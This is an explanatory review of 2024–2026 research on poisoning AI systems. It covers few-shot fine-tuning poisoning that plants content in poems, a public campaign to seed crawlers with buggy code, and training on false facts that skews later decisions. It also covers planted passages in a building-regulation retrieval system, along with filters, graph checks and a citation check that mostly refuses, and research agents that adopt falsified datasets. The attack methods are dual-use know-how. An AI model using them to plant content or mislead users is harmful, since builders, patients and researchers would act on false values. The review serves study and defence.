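An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data may need only a handful of examples and no trigger phrase. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. In the scenario, a company downloads an unchecked dataset to adapt a model for its own use. The attacker wants the model to insert chosen content into its answers on one kind of task and behave normally on everything else.

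The researchers took 1,000 clean examples from 20 ordinary tasks and added 10 poisoned examples of a creative-writing task. In the main experiment, the task was to write a poem from a title. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. It was either one fixed word or name or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America, and it appeared once or five times in each poisoned example. These choices made 16 versions of the attack for each model.

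The planted content appeared in an average of 38.8% of poems across all models and versions. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models, with a maximum of 91.5%. The average better reflects a typical attack, but an attacker who tried several versions first could get closer to the maximum.

The planted content appeared in 0.47% of answers on unrelated tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. A company that tested its model only on general knowledge or on tasks other than poetry would have seen almost nothing wrong.

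When the attacker wanted one fixed word or name, mentioning it five times per example worked 57.7% of the time, compared with 26.0% for a single mention. Some models also learned a general rule from the ten examples. The poisoned data for the "any year" version contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, 82% of which were not in the poisoned data. A filter for the seven original years would have missed most of the results. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen.

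Success fell as the requested text grew longer, from 33.7% at 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words when one fixed item appeared once. It was also lower on the two other tasks, at 22.0% for expanding a short summary into a story and 12.3% for writing a story around given facts. The instructions for those tasks averaged 35 and 56 words, compared with three for a poem title. Sun and colleagues suggest that a detailed input leaves less room for planted content. If so, a model that summarises long patient records would be harder to poison this way than one that writes freely, but three creative-writing tasks are weak evidence for that.

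The fine-tuning method mattered more than model size. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small added set. Attacks succeeded 43.1% of the time on average with LoRA, compared with 4.7% when the researchers trained all the parameters. They attribute the gap to the poison being diluted across more parameters. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, may explain part of it, because it was ten times lower in full fine-tuning. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Full fine-tuning may therefore not protect a company from poisoned data.

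PoisonForge doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters in this kind of attack, because the clean dataset always had 1,000 examples. In a preliminary test, success rose with 20 poisoned examples instead of 10 (from 4.8% to 28.6% for one version), but their share doubled too.

### Public campaigns to poison training data

Some people are openly trying to damage AI models in this way. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to hide links to poisoned data in their pages, so that crawlers collecting training text will follow them. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. On the project's website, its organizers call machine intelligence a threat to humanity and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine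 intelligence systems".

Five people, some of them employees of large American AI companies, are behind Poison Fountain, according to a report in The Register that Red Hot Cyber summarises. Both Red Hot Cyber and SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* trace the idea to research showing that a small amount of malicious data can be enough to poison a model. According to Red Hot Cyber, the main inspiration was Anthropic's October 2025 study.

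That study gives the project less support than its organisers seem to think. Faulty code has no trigger and competes with an enormous amount of working code, so its effect should depend much more on its share of the corpus. It might do more harm in a little-used programming language, with few good examples to outweigh it.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of general damage. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was poisoned, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

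$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are fitted numbers that changed with model size and training length. The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by filtering. Removing 90% of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of 100 if a is 2, but only by a factor of about four if a is 0.6.

Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent a should normally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly as poison enters, yet the exponents they measured were not whole numbers. To explain this, they propose that much of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples, and that training which limits the influence of such examples also loses some of the honest ones. In an exactly solvable simplified model, q describes how quickly extreme examples become rarer. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when data is limited relative to the size of the problem,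 and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. With q = 3, these are 0.6 and about 1.33. The link from this model to real language models is still a hypothesis, but a poisoning campaign that relies on its share of the corpus has to grow as the corpus grows.

No one seems to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many website owners will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter the data out.

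The successes of other campaigns probably came through live search, as with bixonimania, rather than training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning that gained 46,000 followers within months of its creation in January. Such misinformation groups once got the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, with himself first, and Google's AI repeated it in less than 24 hours.

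Public campaigns are also poor evidence of how often backdoors occur, because their organisers want attention, while an attacker who planted a working trigger would have good reason to keep it secret. The backdoor could remain for as long as the model was in use, unless the attacker used the trigger where someone noticed or an audit searched the model for planted behaviour.

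## False facts that change later decisions

A false statement learned in training can affect any answer that depends on it, whereas a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Researchers usually test for this damage by asking the model about the false statement. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025), for example, found that continued training on plausible misinformation flipped more than 55% of responses from the correct answer to the false one. But a hospital or a ministry uses what a model knows for other tasks, such as writing a briefing or choosing between options. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that a model's answer about a fact poorly predicts the decisions that depend on that fact.

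### A guessing game with a fixed rule

The researchers taught models false capitals. In the basic recipe, the training text contained 465 true statements about the capital of each of 43 countries. For 11 of these countries, they also added 1,000 false statements each, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The text contained no trigger and no mention of a game.

Each poisoned model had a control trained from the same base model on the same text in the same order, except that the added statements named the true capital. Any further training can change how a model behaves, so comparing a poisoned model with the base model would not show which changes occurred because the statements were false.

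The game for one country then ran as follows:

1. A board shows eight city cards: the true capital, the planted one and six others.
2. The model, which does not see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the country's capital is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule compares the seven answers with the pattern that each card would produce and picks the closest match.

Because the rule never changes, a different pick can only come from different answers. The researchers grouped the cities so that the patterns of any two cards differ on exactly four questions. On a board for France, three of the eight patterns might look like this:

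| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin (planted) | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rome (other) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

A model that consistently answers for Paris produces the first row. If it gives Berlin's answer to question 1 only, its answers differ from the Paris row once and from the Berlin row three times, so the rule still picks Paris. If it gives Berlin's answers to questions 1, 2 and 5, the rule picks Berlin. If it gives Berlin's answers to questions 1 and 2 only, Paris, Berlin and Rome tie with two mismatches each, and the rule breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer. The rule can therefore pick Rome even though every answer the model gave matches Paris or Berlin.

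### False answers and false decisions

Tian and Rizoiu ran this test on eight open models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters. They first compared how likely each model was to complete sentences about the country's capital with the planted capital and with the true one. After poisoning, the planted capital was likelier in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In the game, poisoned models picked the planted capital more often than their controls did, but only by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rise was smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.1% to 2.8%, and largest in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 6.9% to 21.3%. With four times as many false statements, the rise was still only 4.5 to 17.2 points in the six models tested.

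Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the planted capital in 100% of direct comparisons and 94.5% of choices among eight cities. But on a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, its answer matched the planted capital on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained models. Much of the drop therefore came from changing the form of the question, before the rule had corrected any errors.

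The training text may also have limited the effect, because the false statements came from just five sentence templates. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) planted false facts through up to 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, the model generally applied the planted facts, except for the most absurd ones. When the researchers varied the documents more but kept their number fixed, the model used the false fact much more widely, though its answers to direct questions barely changed. A false story that spreads through many different articles may therefore affect decisions more than the game suggests.

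### Errors beyond the planted answer

Counting only how often a model chose the planted capital understates the damage. Game accuracy fell after false training in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the planted capital only 10.3 points more often. The other 16.1 points of the drop came from choosing cities that no false statement had named as that country's capital.

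Some of these errors probably came from mixing two answers, as mixing Paris and Berlin can produce Rome. Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separated the two capitals, but rose slightly on questions that put them in the same group. The damage to Gemma seems to have been broader. In a separate run with fewer false statements, its accuracy fell on both kinds of question, even though the planted capital doesn't change the answer to the second kind. An investigator who searched Gemma's mistakes for the planted city would have missed most of them.

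The controls matter most for interpreting broad benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B scored 77.35% on MMLU before training, 72.97% after training on a false capital and 73.28% after the matching true training. Most of the 4.4-point loss therefore came from the extra training itself, and the 0.3-point difference between false and true training could easily be chance. In another experiment, the researchers taught the same model that the spleen is on the right side of the body. Its answers to all 12 targeted questions about the spleen's position changed to the false one, but it still answered both MMLU questions about the spleen's location correctly, so the benchmark did not detect the falsehood. Medical tests also failed to detect the poisoning in the medical models.

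### Facts that pass a direct test

With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the true capital still beat the planted one in 15 of 33 direct tests (11 countries in each of three runs) of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. An auditor relying on these tests would have cleared those facts, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the poisoned smaller model chose the planted capital and its control chose the true one. For the larger model, they accounted for 12 of 18 such boards.

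Two truthful models also disagree sometimes, so Tian and Rizoiu trained a second control, B, which differed from the first control, A, only in its random seed. They then subtracted the normal disagreement from the effect of the poisoned model, P:

$$\text{excess} = T(A,P) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,T(A,B) + T(B,A)\,]$$

Here T(X,Y) is the share of boards on which model X picks the true capital and model Y picks the planted one. In the smaller model, the excess was 6.1 points for facts that passed the direct test and 6.6 for facts that failed. Both figures are uncertain by several points either way, but an auditor clearly could have learned little about the decisions from the test result.

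The model's underlying probabilities explain how this can happen. For the facts that later passed, the true capital was typically about 100 million times as likely per token as the false one in the truthful control, but only about 1.16 times as likely after poisoning. For the facts that failed, the false capital ended up about 1.35 times as likely as the true one. The facts that passed and those that failed therefore differed only slightly, since both ended up near even odds.

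Auditors who looked at the size of the margin instead of the verdict would not have reliably identified the countries whose decisions changed. The correlation ranged from −0.63 to +0.77 across settings and runs. Each calculation used only 11 countries, so a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed.

The wording of a task can determine whether a planted false fact affects the answer. When the researchers asked one poisoned model for Chile's currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and then the euro. Only four prompts from one model passed all their checks, so this result doesn't show how often the problem occurs. In the unfiltered results from three models, naming the capital first produced the planted city's currency or continent on 63 of 231 questions, compared with one when the models gave only the final answer.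 Writing out intermediate steps, which often improves accuracy, could therefore let a false fact change the final answer.

### What correction repaired

The simplest repair, further training on text without the false statements, did not make them fade. In one Qwen experiment, 2,048 more training steps on other text raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true statements worked much better in direct tests, but in one study it left game accuracy below chance. That study had replaced every true statement about the target countries with a false one. After correction, the true capital won 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but game accuracy averaged 10.8%, compared with 12.5% for random picks. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

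Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the factual answer but not the decisions built on it. However, the poisoned models had scored between 81% and 94% in the game before the correction, which suggests that the correction damaged decisions that had been mostly right. The same training did not harm the clean models, so the earlier poisoning must have contributed, but the experiment does not identify how. The corrected models rarely went back to the planted capital, picking it on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not it was the right answer.

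This collapse occurred in one model with 1.5 billion parameters, over three runs. Corrected Llama and Gemma models also did badly, but so did their clean controls, so poisoning may not have been the cause.

In a more realistic version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, as they would on the web. After correction, the true capital won 98.8% of direct comparisons, while game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. But the true capital's lead over the false one was still much smaller than in corrected clean models.

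Stating the true fact in the prompt may be a better remedy when an organisation knows which fact is at risk. In a small pilot with one corrected model, this raised correct decisions from 43 of 55 to all 55.

### The arson story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a false claim that people had really spread. On 6 January 2020, during severe bushfires, police in New South Wales announced legal action, ranging from cautions to criminal charges, against 183 people. According to the announcement, which The Beagle printed as *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far* (2020), police had charged 24 people for allegedly lighting fires on purpose. They had also taken action against 53 people for allegedly ignoring a fire ban and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match.

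The next day, newspapers reported 183 arrests under the headline "Arson arrest toll soars", according to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), which rated the claim false. Facebook posts repeated the claim. An official inquiry later found only 11 deliberate attempts to light bushfires, according to the BBC's *Australia fires*.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on text that included 100 passages from these posts. The passages made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text. They ran each version three times and asked 12 questions about the fires in each run. In a separate test, they asked how many people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, then applied two fixed rules to the answer. One rule checked whether the number exceeded 50, and the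 other whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, is below both thresholds.

| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests (of 36) | Answers with a wrong number of people charged (of 36) | Wrong outcomes under the fixed rules (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 | 17 | 86 |
| Corrected posts | 3 | 18 | 48 |
| Neutral text | 1 | 2 | 68 |

The effect is clearest in the first column. Thirteen of the 15 false claims appeared in answers to questions that did not mention arson, and seven of nine requests for a public briefing produced a false claim. The rate ranged from 2 to 8 answers out of 12 between runs. Only seven of the 15 claims included the number 183. Others put the number of arson arrests at 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false claims.

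A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the training passages said "arrests for arson", the claim that there had been arson arrests appeared in 7 of 12 model answers if the passages gave the true number, 24, and in 8 of 12 if they gave 183. When the passages described alleged charges instead, the claim appeared in no answers with either number. The false claim came from the wording, so correcting only the number would not have removed it.

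The numerical results are harder to interpret. As training on the misleading text continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong outcomes under the fixed rules rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which also exceeds both limits. Wrong outcomes also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, often because those models answered 133 too, so the false posts can account for only part of the errors. Models trained on the corrected posts gave a wrong number of people charged about as often as those trained on the false ones, which suggests that a model this small could not reliably retain the number.

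As in the game, information in the prompt helped. When the researchers explained the legal categories correctly, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts included a claim of arson arrests, although three still had the wrong number of charges.

### Auditing decisions as well as answers

An audit that uses only direct questions can wrongly clear a model, even if nobody has poisoned it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes a benchmark of 300 false premises that models may correct when shown alone but accept within a routine task. An auditor would therefore need to test the model on the work it will actually do. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used tests of this kind, including practical tasks, questions about a false fact's consequences, and estimates that depend on the fact several steps later.

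Such an audit would still lack a control. Tian and Rizoiu could attribute Gemma's lost accuracy to training on false facts because they had also trained a matching model on true ones. A hospital that buys a model has no matching model to compare it with and would see only that it gets 61.7% of decisions right.

The gap between answers and decisions may be smaller in stronger models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models for probabilities and decisions about kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments. In the best models, one stated probability captured more than 90% of the predictive power that the researchers got from all the other responses combined. Weaker models were much less consistent. None of these models had been deliberately poisoned, so the study does not show whether a planted falsehood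 would affect decisions as consistently.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found evidence for the gap in an artificial setting. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid of walls and doors. They found that the model's internal activity often contained the information it needed even when it chose a poor move. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

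The capital game supports the claim that a direct answer can be a poor guide to a decision, but its percentages do not apply to hospitals or courts. At the main dose, about 35% of the tokens in the basic recipe came from false statements, compared with 0.001% at the lowest harmful dose in the medical study. In the game, a fixed rule rather than the model made each decision by combining seven answers in a way that could correct a mistake. Many real processes lack this safeguard. A system that asks a model for one drug dose and acts on the reply is closer to the direct test, in which the false answer won nearly every time.

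## A poisoned library of building regulations

Many AI systems look up documents each time they answer a question, so a model can repeat a falsehood from those documents that it never learned in training. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested such a system on the UK government's building guidance. With five planted passages per question, the system gave a false value on 33 of 150 questions.

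The study is a master's thesis that covers one system, one language model and one country's rules. Yingyan He registered the hypotheses and statistical tests before the first attack, which makes it harder to choose a favourable comparison after seeing the results.

### How a retrieval system picks its evidence

A retrieval system consists of a document library, a search program called the retriever, and a language model. To prepare the library, software cuts each document into passages and turns every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answering a question then takes three steps:

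1. The retriever turns the question into an embedding.
2. It scores each passage by how similar its embedding is to the question's, often by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.
3. It places the k passages with the highest scores in the prompt, and the model answers from them.

None of these steps changes the model's parameters, so an attacker who can add a document to the library doesn't need access to the model's training. Research agents that download datasets are exposed in a similar way.

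*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the form of this attack that many later studies use. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) A planted passage must meet two conditions: it must rank among the passages that the retriever selects, and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer. A passage that only repeated the question would rank high but offer no answer, so each planted passage had one part for each condition. On a set of general-knowledge questions, planting five passages per question in a library of almost 2.7 million texts produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The attacker in this test had no access to the retriever or the model.

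The first condition is easy to meet in medicine and law too. The peer-reviewed paper *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 225 combinations of medical library, retriever, question set and planted content. The planted document ranked in the top two for 58% to 100% of medical questions, depending on the combination, and for 78% to 92% of legal questions. When GPT-4 reworded the medical questions, the rate was still about 80% in most cases, so an attacker would not need to know a user's exact words.

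Xian and colleagues explain this with the geometry of embeddings. Genuine passages are often not very close to the questions they answer. For one retriever, the average angle between the two was about 70 degrees, where zero would mean the same direction. A document that contains the question q starts out much closer, and adding planted content p barely changes its score:

$$f(q)\cdot f(q \oplus p) \;\approx\; f(q)\cdot f(q) + f(q)\cdot v \;\approx\; f(q)\cdot f(q)$$

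Here f gives the embedding, q ⊕ p is the combined document, and v is the shift that p causes. If p is on a different topic from q, v is nearly perpendicular to f(q), so the middle term is close to zero. The study measured only whether the retriever found the planted text. The building experiment also tested whether a model then treated that text as true.

### 150 questions about building rules

The thesis used LightRAG, an open-source retrieval system, with a commercial model from DeepSeek. The library held the Approved Documents, which give detailed guidance on meeting the building regulations, and the government's manual to those regulations, all divided into 850 passages. LightRAG uses a language model to turn the library into a knowledge graph, which here had 12,113 concepts and 22,751 relations. It then searches both the passages and the graph.

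Of the 150 questions, 120 had numerical answers and 93 concerned life safety, such as the width of an escape stair or the height of a guard rail. Yingyan He prepared a false value for each and tried four kinds of attack. The text attack planted passages that stated the false value in the style of an official rule. The graph attack targeted concepts that appear in several parts of the guidance, such as hot water, with false claims about where a rule applies. A third attack used fake notices of a 2026 amendment, and a fourth adapted the planted text to evade particular defences.

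A text or graph attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the correct values and was not a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and a target counted as misled if the attack succeeded at least twice.

### How often the planted values won

The text attack misled the system on 33 of 150 targets, or 22%. It succeeded all three times on 19 of them and twice on the other 14. It succeeded once on another 24 targets and never on the remaining 93. These figures understate the damage, because about 60% of answers to attacked questions lacked the correct value. Most of those answers did not meet the rule for an attack success, but a builder would still not have received the right number.

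One planted passage per question was enough to meet the retrieval condition, since the system cited it in every answer, but it usually failed to persuade the model. The attack succeeded in 10.7% to 16.0% of answers, depending on which half of the questions was attacked. With five planted passages per question, it succeeded in 21.8% to 26.7%. The extra passages raised the planted share of the cited evidence from about 22% to 42%, and genuine passages made up the rest.

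That competition may partly explain why the success rate was so far below the 97% in *PoisonedRAG*. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave a model only five passages per question, compared with up to 20 in the building system. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses with one planted passage per question and in 96 with five. When a second model judged those 60 responses by meaning, it rated only 35 as clearly endorsing the false claim. Some of the others mentioned the claim only to reject it, so success rates from studies with different scoring rules are hard to compare.

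The graph attack succeeded on 22 targets, fewer than the text attack, although Yingyan He had predicted that it would do better. Twenty targets were vulnerable only to the text attack and nine only to the graph attack. A gap at least that large in that direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which did not meet the thesis's threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. In a follow-up run that searched passages without the graph, the text attack still cut accuracy on attacked questions from 91.5% to 70.7%, so the text attack does not depend on the graph.

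A different kind of graph search did reduce exposure to planted text. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 configurations of retrieval systems. A retriever that follows links between documents was 17 percentage points less likely to fetch a planted passage than one that matches keywords. Fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance by about nine points.

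Whether the false value loosened or tightened a safety rule made no measurable difference. Yingyan He tested both versions on 127 questions, and each succeeded on 23. Both versions succeeded on 13 of the questions, and each succeeded alone on another ten. The test could have missed a difference of up to about seven percentage points, but it showed no sign that the model resisted dangerous changes more than those that would only make a building more expensive.

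The fake amendment notices exposed a weakness in the scoring. Yingyan He tested three of them, and all 18 answers repeated the false value and said that an amendment had replaced the old rule. None counted as a successful attack, and ten counted as fully correct, because the answers usually gave the old value too. One notice lowered the required guard height at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. All six answers about it counted as correct, although a builder who followed them would have installed a guard that was too low.

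Poisoning can also go unnoticed in a medical system because retrieval can improve accuracy even when the library is poisoned. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on systems that look up medical images and text. On one set of true-or-false questions about X-rays, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 67.4% without retrieval, 89.6% on average with a clean library, and 77.9% or 80.4% with a poisoned library, depending on the retriever. A hospital that compared the model only with and without the poisoned library would have seen an improvement and might have approved the system.

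### Confidence in the false answers

Readers got little warning from the wording that more of the answers were wrong. Poisoning lowered the building system's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of answers in assertive language, with words such as "must" or "shall" and no hedging, fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

In a separate run with the text attack, the model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The share of top-rated answers that were right fell from 91.4% with the clean library to 61.6% with the poisoned one. Expected calibration error rose from 0.104 to 0.309. The calculation treats a rating of 5 as 100% confidence, which the model may not have meant, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.49, about the same as guessing.

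These averages hide how misleading the ratings were on the attacked questions, because half of the questions in this run were not under attack. The model gave the top rating to 134 answers to attacked questions, and only 11.9% of those, or 16, were right. The remaining top-rated answers must then have been right about 97% of the time:

$$\frac{0.616 \times 323 - 16}{323 - 134} \approx \frac{183}{189} \approx 97\%$$

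A top rating was still a good sign on untouched questions but a bad one on attacked questions, and users could not have known which kind they had asked. Among the attacked questions, AUROC was 0.188, so right answers usually had lower ratings than wrong ones. The model may have lowered its rating when it detected a conflict between sources, and detecting the conflict would also have made it more likely to give the true value. In the earlier analysis of wording, the share of correct answers that mentioned conflicting sources rose from zero to 9.4% under poisoning.

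### Three defences and many refusals

Yingyan He built three layers of defence and tested every combination of them against the graph attack:

- The retrieval filter ranks passages partly by provenance. It favours documents on a list of approved files and checks that their digital fingerprints match, which pushes unlisted documents out of the prompt.
- The graph check compares numbers in the graph with a table of 145 official values and removes relations that contradict it.
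- The citation check uses a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supports each sentence of the answer. If it cannot confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original document.

The table gives results for 72 attacked questions and 78 untouched ones. Refusals count as wrong in both accuracy columns.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Refusals on attacked questions | Accuracy on attacked questions | Accuracy on untouched questions |
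|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination in the last row stopped every attack by the thesis's definition, but it answered fewer attacked questions correctly than the system with no defence. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would have an attack success rate of zero. The four combinations with the citation check each refused 69% to 80% of attacked questions. With all three layers on, the attack success rate was again zero, but only 16.7% of the answers were correct.

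An attack success rate therefore means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions. Dahal and Xiong found a similar problem with TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between sources. TrustRAG cut the number of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 11 out of 100. But on 200 clean questions, the judging model could not tell whether the answer was right in 147 cases with the defence, compared with 80 without it. The defence may have worked partly by making answers vague. A simpler defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsements from 35 to 61.

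The citation check never found a contradiction in the main test. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them, partly because LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages. The check therefore compared each sentence with many unrelated pieces of text. A version that looked only at the relevant passage might withhold far fewer answers, so the experiment is not strong evidence against citation checking in general.

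The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the graph attack used false claims about where rules applied, which cannot be checked against a table of numbers.

The retrieval filter did much better. It kept out the planted documents because they were not on the approved list, but it didn't recognise false content either. It didn't reduce accuracy on the clean questions because every genuine document was on the list. The result also depended on the settings, since a variant that searched the graph differently lost 32 points of accuracy on clean questions.

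The attacks designed to evade the defences did no better than the ordinary attack, but this is weak evidence that the defences are secure. The retrieval filter selects passages by their source, so it removed every passage these attacks planted, however well written. With only the citation check on, the system answered about 2% of the questions under the ordinary attack, too few to compare.

### Poison in the graph's descriptions

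Five attacked answers still gave the false value with the retrieval filter on, although none of them cited a planted passage. When LightRAG builds its graph, it writes short descriptions of the concepts and relations, often merging text from several documents. These descriptions don't record which document each claim came from. When LightRAG answers a question, it puts the descriptions in the prompt alongside the passages, and none of the three defences inspected the descriptions.

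To see how this happened, Yingyan He captured the full prompts for two attacked questions, three times each, in a later run. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in the descriptions but not in the retrieved passages. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, but they confirm that a false claim can enter the prompt through the descriptions.

A test with a genuine document gives a better idea of how much text can get past the filter. Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered three correctly without the amendment, 17 when it was in the library but not on the approved list, and 16 when it was on the list. The filter had kept the unlisted amendment's passages out of the prompt, but its wording still reached the prompt through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where the researcher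 could trace it.

The filter was less strict than it appeared, because it let through a legitimate update that nobody had approved and would let through a false rule in the same way. Yingyan He recommends approving documents before the system indexes them, so that unapproved text never enters the graph. If an organisation discovers a planted document later, deleting it may not be enough, because the false claim could remain in descriptions the system has already written.

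## Research agents that download falsified datasets

A research agent is an AI system that finds data, analyses it and writes up the results with little supervision. It chooses its own sources from the open web, whereas the building system searched a library that its operator had filled. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether an outsider could exploit this by altering an open dataset and posting the false copy where such agents search. The agents accepted the false data without a caveat in 49.6% of 450 runs and flagged a problem with it in 6.0%.

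In this scenario, an honest scientist writes the prompt, and the outsider has no access to it or to the agent. The falsified dataset contains no hidden commands or trigger.

### Five topics and ten false datasets

For each of five topics, the researchers took genuine open data and made two false versions that pointed in opposite directions.

| Topic | What the genuine data suggested | What the two false versions suggested |
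|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants had barely changed | The gap had grown, or shrunk, since 2021 |
| Births in Europe | Immigration and fertility had little connection | Rising, or falling, immigration was driving the decline in births |
| Generative AI and motivation | People were less motivated on the next task, without AI | Using AI raised motivation, or lowered it more |
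| Police stops in Philadelphia | The rate of stops involving Black drivers was roughly stable | The rate had fallen, or risen, since 2018 |
| Self-driving cars | They had fewer accidents than human drivers, on raw counts | They were more, or less, likely to have a moderate or major accident |

Some versions added invented records for years the original did not cover, and others changed existing values. The documentation for every false dataset also included arguments for the false finding.

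The researchers tested three commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One researcher wrote three prompts for each topic, working independently of the researcher who altered the data. The minimal prompt asked only for research on the topic, the targeted prompt gave some direction on method, and the critical prompt asked the agent to examine limitations and conflicting findings. The researchers ran every combination of the three agents, five topics, two false versions and three prompts five times, for a total of 450 runs.

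To avoid spreading misinformation, the researchers kept the false datasets in private repositories on GitHub, Kaggle, Hugging Face and the Open Science Framework, where people share data and code. They gave the agents a search tool that listed these datasets among public ones, and told the agents to use it before searching more widely. The agents still had to choose from many results, but the tool may have made the false data easier to find than it would be on the open web.

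Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs. A run was a "full success" for the attacker if the false data reached the agent's statistics or conclusions and the agent raised no doubt about the data. It was a "partial success" if the agent added a caveat or noticed an error without suspecting tampering. One of the researchers scored 45 runs by hand as a check, and agreement with the model, corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

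### From download to conclusion

The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.2% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.6% of all runs and partly succeeded in another 9.8%. Among the runs that retrieved the false data, it fully succeeded in about 59%, a rate that depends less on the special search tool than the rate across all runs does.

The share of runs with a false conclusion was probably a little below 49.6%, because runs with only false statistics could also count as full successes. False findings reached the conclusions in 61.3% of runs with the minimal prompt and 26.7% with the critical one. Unless the rate was higher with the targeted prompt than with the minimal one, the average across the prompts cannot exceed 49.8%, and that includes conclusions with a caveat.

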